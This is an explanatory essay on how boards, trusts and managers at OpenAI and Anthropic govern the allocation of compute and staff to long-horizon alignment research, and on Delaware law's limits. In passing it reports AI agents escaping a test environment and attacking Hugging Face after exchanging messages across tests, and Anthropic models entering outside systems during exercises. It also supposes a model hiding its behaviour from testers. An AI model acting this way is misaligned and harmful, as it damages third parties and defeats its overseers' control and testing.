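# Board-level mission control and the allocation of research resources at AI companies

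## What is the gap between controlling a board and steering research?

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have legally bound themselves to pursue a public mission as well as profit. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the board. These arrangements are mission locks, legal devices meant to keep a company to its stated purpose even when its investors or managers would prefer otherwise. They operate through board seats, votes and the wording of the company's purpose. But what a company learns about making AI safe depends more directly on its research allocation, which is how managers divide computing power, staff and priority among research projects from week to week.

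When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust held a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees could in principle replace most of the board. Suppose that an alignment team at such a company needs several thousand chips for three months to find out whether a training method that works on small models still works on large ones. A research manager has given the chips to a product launch, so the team has to wait. No director has voted on this, nobody has broken the charter, and the trustees may never hear that the team asked. The trustees' power over the board helps this kind of research only to the extent that it influences the manager's decision.

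### The legal parts

The law puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, the board either manages the company itself or has others manage it under the board's direction. In large companies, the officers do this work. They are the chief executive, the president and anyone else who holds a post created by the bylaws or the board. Unlike most directors, officers work at the company full time.

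A company's charter, its founding document, is called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware. It must state the company's purposes, but the Delaware Code allows it to give the purpose as any lawful activity. A company that wants to commit itself to something more specific must write that commitment into the charter.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The balancing requirement assigns no weights to the three interests and reserves no money for any of them. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it acknowledged that PBC status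 allows directors to weigh public interests but does not make them answerable to anyone except stockholders.

At both companies, another body has authority over the board. At OpenAI, it is the nonprofit parent, which has no owners. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and made the business a PBC in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time.

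Anthropic thought PBC status was too weak on its own, so it added a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no such beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design as outside counsel, name as enforcers the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not the public.

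### Research that pays late

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some of it has to be finished before a model can be released. Before OpenAI released Astra, a model it had classed as critically capable in cyber operations, it needed isolated test environments, restrictions on the model's network access and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, lists these among the company's measures. The managers of a launch have a reason to support this kind of safety work, because they can't launch without it.

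Long-horizon alignment research has no such sponsor. Its benefits are years away and won't appear in the next product. Long-term interpretability research is an example. Researchers study the computations inside a model in the hope of one day telling whether a system that behaves well in tests has the goals it appears to have. They may need years, and they may fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that "even an extra year or two" spent on advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

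Product work and long-horizon research can address the same topic, but they differ in how soon they are useful. An interpretability tool that helps to clear a model for release next month has become product work, whatever its inventors intended. A company could therefore double its spending on "safety" while its long-horizon research shrank, and a director who saw only the total would take the increase as good news.

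Research projects compete for compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run models, because it is scarce even for companies that buy it on an enormous scale. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the time it listed, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the world's supply of compute to fall short of demand, and in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* he suggested that the company with the most compute would eventually win. On that view, a company that gives chips to a project with a distant payoff puts itself at a visible disadvantage today.

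### From the trustees to the job queue

At the top of the chain, trustees or nonprofit directors decide who sits on the company's board, but their power may not extend below it. Anthropic's trust, for instance, cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. What trustees see depends largely on what they ask for. Under the 2023 design, Morley and colleagues explain, Anthropic's trustees get advance notice of certain major actions by the board and can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some. The way chips are divided among projects in a given quarter is unlikely to require such notice, so the trustees would have to know to ask about it.

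Company directors have wider powers. They appoint and remove the chief executive, approve or refuse budgets, large contracts and strategy, and can hand work to committees. Their view of the company comes mostly from papers and presentations that officers prepare, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. Directors also have little time. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At OpenAI, the committee with the strongest safety powers, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its members are part-time too, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works for the committee on oversight. The SSC's chair, the computer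 scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. But while someone has to bring a model before a committee for release, no one has to bring it a research project that never got its chips.

The chief executive decides how much the company spends, roughly how its compute is split between customers and research, and who leads the research. A handful of senior people give the chief executive summaries and bring up the disputes they could not settle among themselves.

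Below that sit the heads of research. OpenAI has two, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview with investors, covers how they prioritise compute, among other topics. People in these posts choose which projects get the large training runs and how the teams divide the remaining compute. They are probably the most senior people in the company who regularly see requests for compute for alignment work and for product launches side by side.

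Team leads divide their share of resources among experiments and people. They know the work firsthand, including what it would take to get an answer. They also decide what to ask for. A lead who expects a refusal may not ask, and then nobody higher up has a record of the shortage.

The scheduler, the software that matches computing jobs to free machines, is the last link in the chain. By 2021, according to Contrary Research, OpenAI was running clusters of 7,500 machines with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing them. A scheduler only applies quotas and priorities that people have set, and its logs can show whose job ran, on how many chips and after how long a wait. These logs may therefore be the most exact record of how a company allocates its research resources, although they are kept at the point in the chain furthest from its trustees.

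Problems are not automatically reported up such a chain. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, describes earlier warnings. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. In late June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. There is no public record of whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier failures, though that does not show that the committee was uninformed. The SSC exists to oversee security failures like these, and managers have much less reason to report that a team has been short of chips for a year.

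### Two claims about control

One view is that mission locks, which control board seats and corporate purpose, would not stop managers from underfunding long-horizon alignment research. This does not imply that managers would act in bad faith.

Part of the difficulty is that a broad purpose can justify many different decisions. The manager who gave the chips to the launch can argue that the launch serves the mission, since revenue pays for research and a company without leading models has little to study. Anthropic made this argument about itself in its 2023 announcement, writing that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, that commercial success helps fund them, and that public benefit and profit do not conflict in most daily decisions. That may well be true of each decision on its own, but a long series of such decisions could leave the distant work with very little,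 even if none of them looked like a departure from the charter.

Replacing a director is a drastic and slow response to a dispute over chips. To use this power well, a trustee would have to learn of the shortage, be confident that the managers had misjudged it, and believe that a new director would change what a research head does several levels below the board.

The opposing view is that choosing the right people makes detailed control unnecessary. Its defenders can accept nearly everything above. Research is hard to judge from outside, and a trustee who overruled a research head on the use of a cluster would often be wrong. They would argue that it is better to pick directors who care about the mission and let them pick a chief executive who will fund long-horizon work without being asked. Anthropic seems to have intended something like this. It did not expect the trust to intervene in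 day-to-day decisions, but thought the trust could ensure that leaders had an incentive to take catastrophic risks seriously. The people who choose directors may also know the field. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the trust's first five members, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board and to the SSC.

At Anthropic the argument now depends on the founders at least as much as on the trustees. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's filing, which describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would bend to neither business nor political pressure. In a message carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise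 on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the talent that had built its models would have to turn more than before towards "double- and triple-checking" that they are safe. This is a serious public commitment that would be awkward to abandon. But he gave no amount, and checking existing systems is closer to the work a product needs than to research whose benefits are years away.

*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, complains that shareholders must simply have faith in the founders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worries instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, trustees could choose capable and honest directors who have no particular view on how much alignment research a company should do.

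The disagreement is about whether concern for the mission passes from the board to the people running research. Directors who have it must find a chief executive who shares it, who must find research heads who share it, and at each step the candidate also has to be good at shipping models. The better evidence comes from cases where a launch and a long-horizon project needed the same chips, and whether anyone above the research managers changed who got them. A generous alignment budget would not settle the question, because founders who believe in the work might have paid for it with no trust or nonprofit above them.

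## Who decides how compute and staff are shared out?

At OpenAI, the heads of research, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, divide research compute according to a ranking of projects. Every one to two months, they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and put them in order. Chen described this process in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview. He wants the roughly 500 people in research to know the company's priorities, and he treats the division of compute as one way of telling them.

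A board could hardly keep up with this process. If directors met four times a year, the ranking would have changed between one and three times since their last meeting. Even Chen and Pachocki must be stretched, because spending an hour on each project would take 300 hours, or more than seven full working weeks, about as long as the interval between rankings. They have to rely on what team leads tell them, and every team lead wants more chips. Chen said that people are "very creative" about making backroom deals for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, so the spreadsheet may not fully match what the machines are running.

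Chen said the hardest decisions are those where he has to tell a team that OpenAI can't fund its project right now. Work outside the main priorities can continue, but it has to be "clearly number two". If the top projects can use every available chip, a lower-priority team may be little better off than one he has turned down.

Chen's account also supports the view that a company can trust good managers with distant goals. He said OpenAI spends more compute on exploring new ideas than on training the models it releases, and warned against shipping small updates just to get ahead of a competitor for a few weeks. His example was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI bet on them more than two years before the interview, when its existing training methods were working well and few people saw a reason to invest in anything else.

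So these managers can be patient. But the reasoning bet was aimed at more capable models, and Chen defends such bets by arguing that a company that wins at research will find it easy to create value. Long-horizon alignment research may never produce a better product, so a manager could believe in exploratory research and still rank an alignment project 200th.

### Refusals and closed teams

OpenAI had a more formal process a few years ago. It reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute to Superalignment, an alignment team, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the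 refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, and OpenAI did not respond to him. The sources may have been unfair about the reasons for the refusals, but their account matches Chen's on who had the power to refuse. Executives allocated the chips, and nobody in Kahn's account asked the board to review a refusal.

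Managers can also redirect staff by closing a team. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. In May 2026 she testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its charitable mission. According to the news site Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left.

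Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. Her testimony illustrates how a line of research can end without anyone forbidding it. Once the team was gone, the work could continue only if another manager had an opening for someone to do it. Her testimony does not establish who decided to close the team.

The trial also heard a video deposition from Natasha McCauley, who sat on the nonprofit's board from 2018 to 2023. She said the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She and her colleagues had come to doubt whether they could trust what the chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling them. If they could not trust his account of major events, they could not have checked how he and his managers were dividing up chips.

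David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about how nonprofits normally work. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his description of a board's role was conventional. He said that a board oversees officers and employees but does not manage the organisation itself, and that one of its most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had misled colleagues about whether it needed one. Schizer said that no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Nobody asked him about a chief executive who followed every rule but gave an alignment team fewer chips than it needed.

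Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, a board member and a leader of its Superalignment team, testified that the team was doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The article doesn't include any comments from him on how the company decided how much compute the team should get.

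### Customers and researchers on the same chips

Chen and Pachocki divide the compute that goes to research. Someone above them has to decide how much research gets, because the same chips can also serve customers.

Greg Brockman testified at the trial that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly three times OpenAI's compute budget for 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. Mint noted that this was more than the $7.3 billion Anthropic had recorded for all of 2025.

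The most detailed public estimate of how OpenAI divides compute between research and customers is Epoch AI's, for 2024. It is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute for 2024 at $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) at about $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of compute spending.

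Assuming a three-year spread instead would add another billion. The documents' figures for the last quarter of the year were projections, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI combined training and research because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from its prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* took the total and subtracted the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder is a minimum for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

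| | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | $1.8 billion | about $5 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | $1.02 billion | at least $1.20 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | $2.38 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic also told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. A customer would therefore probably have paid to use any chip that a researcher uses.

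According to the same figures, Anthropic earned about $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 a year later. At the later rate, giving a research team $10 million worth of chips means forgoing as much as $68 million in sales. This is a rough estimate based on an average, and the next customer might pay less, but research now costs the company much more in lost revenue than it did a year earlier.

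Anthropic's managers cut the share of compute used to serve customers from up to 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to up to 27 per cent a year later, while the share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 51 per cent to at least 66 per cent. Customers therefore don't simply crowd out research, though much of that larger share presumably went into the next generation of models, which Anthropic expects to sell.

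Brockman has described the same competition at OpenAI. In a video discussed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch new features and invest in research. In a later interview, summarised in Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, he said that OpenAI's list of top priorities had only two items, a personal assistant and an agent that can solve difficult problems for users, and that the company did not have enough compute to support both.

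Alignment teams are not the only ones to lose compute. According to two slightly different accounts, OpenAI's leaders also took it from Sora, the company's well-known video generator. Machine Heart's summary reports that OpenAI kept the product but moved its compute to another line of models. In *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's audited accounts, 周 (2026) writes that Altman told all staff to concentrate on the company's chatbot, and that OpenAI then shelved several expensive side projects, including Sora.

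Boards may have more influence over how much compute a company has than over how it is divided. Mint reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing capacity over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of the contracts. Such contracts normally go to the board for approval. They determine how much compute managers can share out, and the company will need revenue from customers to pay for them. A board that approves them therefore adds to the pressure to use the compute commercially, even if it never discusses research.

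### How much goes to alignment

None of these breakdowns lists alignment research separately. Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for OpenAI includes everything from training a new model to basic research, and the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic includes staff using Claude for their own work.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models, which directly produced the versions people could use, cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of its spending on R&D compute. The remaining 90 per cent went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it estimated the number of calculations and converted that into a price.

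This agrees with Chen's remark that exploration uses more compute than training the released model. It also suggests that managers have much discretion. About $4.5 billion of compute in 2024 went to work that never directly produced a released model, and alignment projects had to compete for some of it. But much of this exploration had a fairly short horizon because it was preparation for the next launch. For example, a team might run a small experiment to decide how to train next year's model.

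Later figures are larger but no more specific. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* shows OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rising to a projected $9 billion in 2025. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates the company's total R&D spending that year at $16 billion. 周 reported that the audited R&D figure was about $19 billion, and Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) put spending across the whole company at $34 billion. The R&D estimate was fairly close for an outside estimate of such a secretive company, but the $3 billion error could still be larger than everything OpenAI spent on alignment.

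Even someone with access to the accounts would have to decide what to count. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* explains that there is no clean way to measure the R&D that went into a given product, because the total depends on whether one includes earlier models and failed experiments. Alignment work is similarly hard to separate out, since a method for training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A total for "safety" could also include the tests and monitoring that a launch needs anyway.

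The percentage also depends on which total is used. Suppose that Anthropic had used $300 million of compute on alignment research in the first half of 2026. That would be 3.4 per cent of all its compute, or up to 5 per cent of its compute for training, research and internal use. Both percentages would be accurate, so a company could publish whichever it preferred. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment had a similar problem. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate its 20 per cent.

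Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to Kahn, and Chen gave the size of the research organisation as 500 in December 2025. These figures don't establish that 5 per cent of the researchers worked on alignment, because they are a year and a half apart and people on other teams may have worked on it too. A head count is also a poor measure of what a team can do. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment published some research, on how a weaker model can control a stronger one, but that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

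### Who acted in the summer of 2026

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its higher-risk training in 2026, The Indian Express reported. It did so after four of its models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The company blamed a test environment that it had meant to keep off the internet, and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. In a separate decision that year, it delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

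These decisions had a commercial downside. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay their release. A company that cared only about its next launch would have been reluctant to wait a month.

It is much less clear who at Anthropic made the decisions. The Indian Express attributes them all to "the company" and mentions no role for any manager, director or trustee. The chief executive may have acted alone and told the board afterwards, or the directors may have insisted on the decisions. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's SSC says the committee formally asked for a delay twice. Anthropic's pauses are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but we can't credit them to its trust without knowing what the trustees or the directors they elected did.

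The pauses were also a response to security problems. A break-in at another organisation is hard to ignore, and a stolen model would hurt shareholders as much as anyone else, so managers had strong reasons to act even if they gave no thought to the mission.

The delay probably also freed some chips. Anthropic pools its compute, so other work could use whatever the new model would have used that month, and customers were already waiting. Alignment researchers would have benefited only if a manager had decided to give them some of that compute.

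## What does company law leave to directors and to managers?

A board could make such decisions itself instead of leaving them to managers. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provides that a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "managed by" would let directors allocate chips project by project, while "under the direction of" lets them leave almost everything to officers. Few boards actually manage their companies, as Laster (2023) noted in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company cases, cited an estimate that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year.

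Directors who want more control over research have several lawful ways to get it. Officers' duties come from the bylaws or from a board resolution, so a board could resolve that the chief scientist may not move compute out of alignment work without the board's consent. It could also use a committee. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains that a board can delegate almost all its authority to committees of directors. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may have only one member, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that need a shareholder vote. A single director who understood alignment research could therefore hold full authority over its budget. Directors also don't have to depend on managers for advice. The law protects them when they rely in good faith on officers' reports or on outside experts, provided the company chose those experts with reasonable care.

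Nothing in Delaware law stops a board from fixing a research budget for five years. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware company law, counts long-term plans and strategies among the decisions that belong to the board. Directors leave research allocation to managers because they lack the time and knowledge to do it themselves, and because other boards do the same.

Trustees and parent organisations are in a weaker position, because section 141(a) gives the company's own directors the power to manage it unless the charter provides otherwise. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) struck down an agreement that required an investment bank's board to get its founder's consent before taking 18 categories of action. Laster wrote that the founder could have secured most of what he wanted through the charter, but not through a contract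 that left the board unable to use its own judgment. A 2004 ruling, available on Justia, had upheld a charter clause that restricted directors' authority. Later in 2024, Delaware's legislature gave companies more freedom to make agreements like the one in Moelis, so that ruling is no longer a reliable guide to what a contract can do. A company that wanted its trustees to have a veto over cuts to alignment research would still be safest putting it in the charter.

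### A budget cut in court

Courts rarely interfere with directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted properly, and they will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. According to the State of Delaware's guide, this holds even if the decision proves unwise. The standard of due care is low, because a court will normally intervene only over gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* (2008) quotes William Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery in the 1990s, as saying that judges examine "the good faith or rationality of the process employed", not the content of the decision.

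Suppose a listed AI company, a public benefit corporation, spent $400 million on compute for alignment research last year. Its managers propose $200 million for next year and want to use the rest to train a new product. The seven directors read a paper from the head of research and question her for an hour. They also hear from the leader of the alignment team, who objects. They approve the cut by six to one. Some of them own shares in the company, but none has any other private interest in the outcome.

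The alignment team could not sue over the cut as employees, and members of the public could not sue even if the charter names humanity as the beneficiary of the company's work. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can enforce the duty to balance profit, public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, and at that price $2 million would buy just under 18,000 shares, about a millionth of the company. Thousands of investors could probably meet that test.

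In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must own the full 2 per cent. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* put OpenAI's value in early 2026 at more than $500 billion, which would make the minimum stake worth over $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26 per cent, and Microsoft, with 27 per cent, would qualify, but an individual with a few shares and a concern for safety would not.

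If a pension fund with enough shares did sue, it would probably bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the fund would first have to give specific reasons why asking these directors to sue themselves would be pointless.

The fund might then argue that the directors were careless. They had a paper, questioned the person responsible and heard the main objection, so a judge would be unlikely to find gross negligence. Delaware also lets companies include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

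Or the fund might argue that the directors failed to balance the three interests. Under the public benefit statute, directors meet this requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The managers' argument that a successful product will pay for more research later satisfies that test, even if it is mistaken.

A claim of disloyalty would be more dangerous to directors, because a charter cannot shield them from damages for disloyalty. But owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing decision. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides that it does. A company could give its public benefit clause much more force by adding a sentence to that effect, although this might make it harder to find directors.

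The fund would have a better case if the board had voted without reading anything, or if most of the directors had owned part of a firm that stood to profit from the new product. Even then, winning might not restore the alignment budget, because a judge could set the vote aside and a properly informed board without conflicts could make the same decision.

The rule protects directors just as well when they spend more. If the board had doubled the alignment budget to $800 million, a shareholder who complained about lost profits would have faced the same presumption and the same public benefit statute. Public benefit status therefore makes long-horizon research easier to defend for a board that already wants to fund it, but puts very little pressure on a board that does not.

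The statute does require a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must cover the objectives its board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, and the facts about how well the company has done. Under the Delaware Code, a company has to report more often, or publicly, only if its own charter or bylaws require it, although Ebrahim describes the statement as an annual report to shareholders and the public. The board chooses the standards. If it used the share of research compute that goes to long-horizon alignment work, shareholders would see the cut from $400 million to $200 million, but it could instead use the number of safety papers published, which might go up in the same year.

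A board may never vote on such a cut. Managers could cut the same $200 million by turning down one request for chips after another, leaving no board decision for a court to review. The fund would then have to argue that the directors had failed to oversee the company.

### What directors have to watch

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that, without grounds for suspicion, directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing. Allen revised this in the 1996 Caremark case, which Laster's McDonald's opinion recounts. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for giving senior managers and the board timely and accurate information about its legal compliance and business performance.

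He deliberately made this duty hard to enforce. A director would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, because a test that was easier for shareholders to meet might discourage capable people from joining boards. In 2006 the Supreme Court adopted his reasoning and said directors could break the duty either by setting up no reporting system at all or by having one and consciously ignoring it. In both cases, a shareholder has to show bad faith.

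The best-known successful claim was brought against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products made many people ill, killed three and led the company to recall everything it had sold (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations in general and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors to go ahead. According to JD Supra's summary of the opinion, the duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if reports at the managers' discretion were enough on a matter "essential and mission critical" to the company. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food regulations, but the court rejected this argument, according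 to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Following the regulations did not mean that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors received no regular reports about it. The judge let their main claim proceed.

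A shareholder might try to extend these cases to alignment research. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was critical to its whole business. A company that makes only AI models, and whose charter promises to develop them responsibly, could hardly deny that it is critical for those models to pursue the goals people intend. Its managers probably decide for themselves whether to tell the board how much alignment work they have turned down, just as Blue Bell's managers decided whether to tell their board about food safety. Allen's description of the duty also covered business performance, not only breaches of the law.

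The claim would probably still fail. Blue Bell and Boeing had to comply with detailed safety rules, and people died when their products failed, whereas no law prescribes how much alignment research an AI company must do. Judges have also been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against directors of Citigroup, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of trouble in the American mortgage market. Managers who use chips for products instead of research are also taking a business risk, even if the consequences could be far worse than Citigroup's losses. Jones Day did not expect even the Blue Bell ruling to bring a "sea change" in directors' duties.

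Directors of an AI company face less legal risk if they monitor its compliance with the law, the results of dangerous-capability tests and serious security incidents. Laws that require outside audits may add to that list. Long-horizon research would be added only if a court took an unusually broad view of what is critical to the company. Even then, directors would have to set up a reporting system and take its warnings seriously, but they would not have to fund the research at any particular level. A one-page quarterly report showing that alignment compute had fallen by half might be all the law required, though even that is more than many directors see now.

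Directors have less freedom once they know about a danger. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its board would have risked a claim that it had ignored a warning if it had deliberately done nothing about the company's test environments. But the board could have responded with stronger isolation and better monitoring, and a court would have been unlikely to ask whether the company should also have funded research that might produce results in 2032. The oversight duty may therefore favour safety work with quick results, which already gets chips more easily than longer-term research.

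An airline case that Laster discusses shows a similar difference between present and distant dangers. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that officers of Tower Air might be liable for doing nothing about reports of poor aircraft maintenance. "Lives are on the line," the judges wrote. The officers also allegedly failed to tell the directors what neglecting the engines would cost the company in the long term. The judges were "less sure" about that allegation and left the question open.

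### Officers' own duty to report

The McDonald's case extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. He had himself been disciplined for harassment. Laster ruled that an officer must try in good faith to gather the information needed for the job and must deal with serious warnings or report them upward. For most officers, this duty covers only their own area. Laster let the claim against Fairhurst go ahead. By 2019 the directors had discussed the problem with managers, who were revising the harassment policy and expanding training, and in March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, as Goodwin (2023) reports.

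If OpenAI's chief scientist is an officer in the legal sense, this duty bears more directly on research allocation than any duty the directors owe. If an alignment team found strong evidence that a model about to be released was hiding its real behaviour from testers, and the chief scientist kept this from the chief executive and the board, that could well be a breach. Refusing the same team 2,000 chips for a study with an uncertain result almost certainly would not be, because a breach requires bad faith. Team leads know most about what their projects lack, but they are usually employees and not officers, so the ruling does not cover them.

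The McDonald's opinion also mentions the people who run a company's compliance programme, who get stronger support. Under the federal guidelines for sentencing companies, they should have adequate resources and direct access to the board or one of its committees. A company with an effective programme can receive a lighter sentence if convicted, so it has a financial reason to follow this advice. The head of an alignment team has no comparable claim to resources or the board's attention.

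### Boards without shareholders

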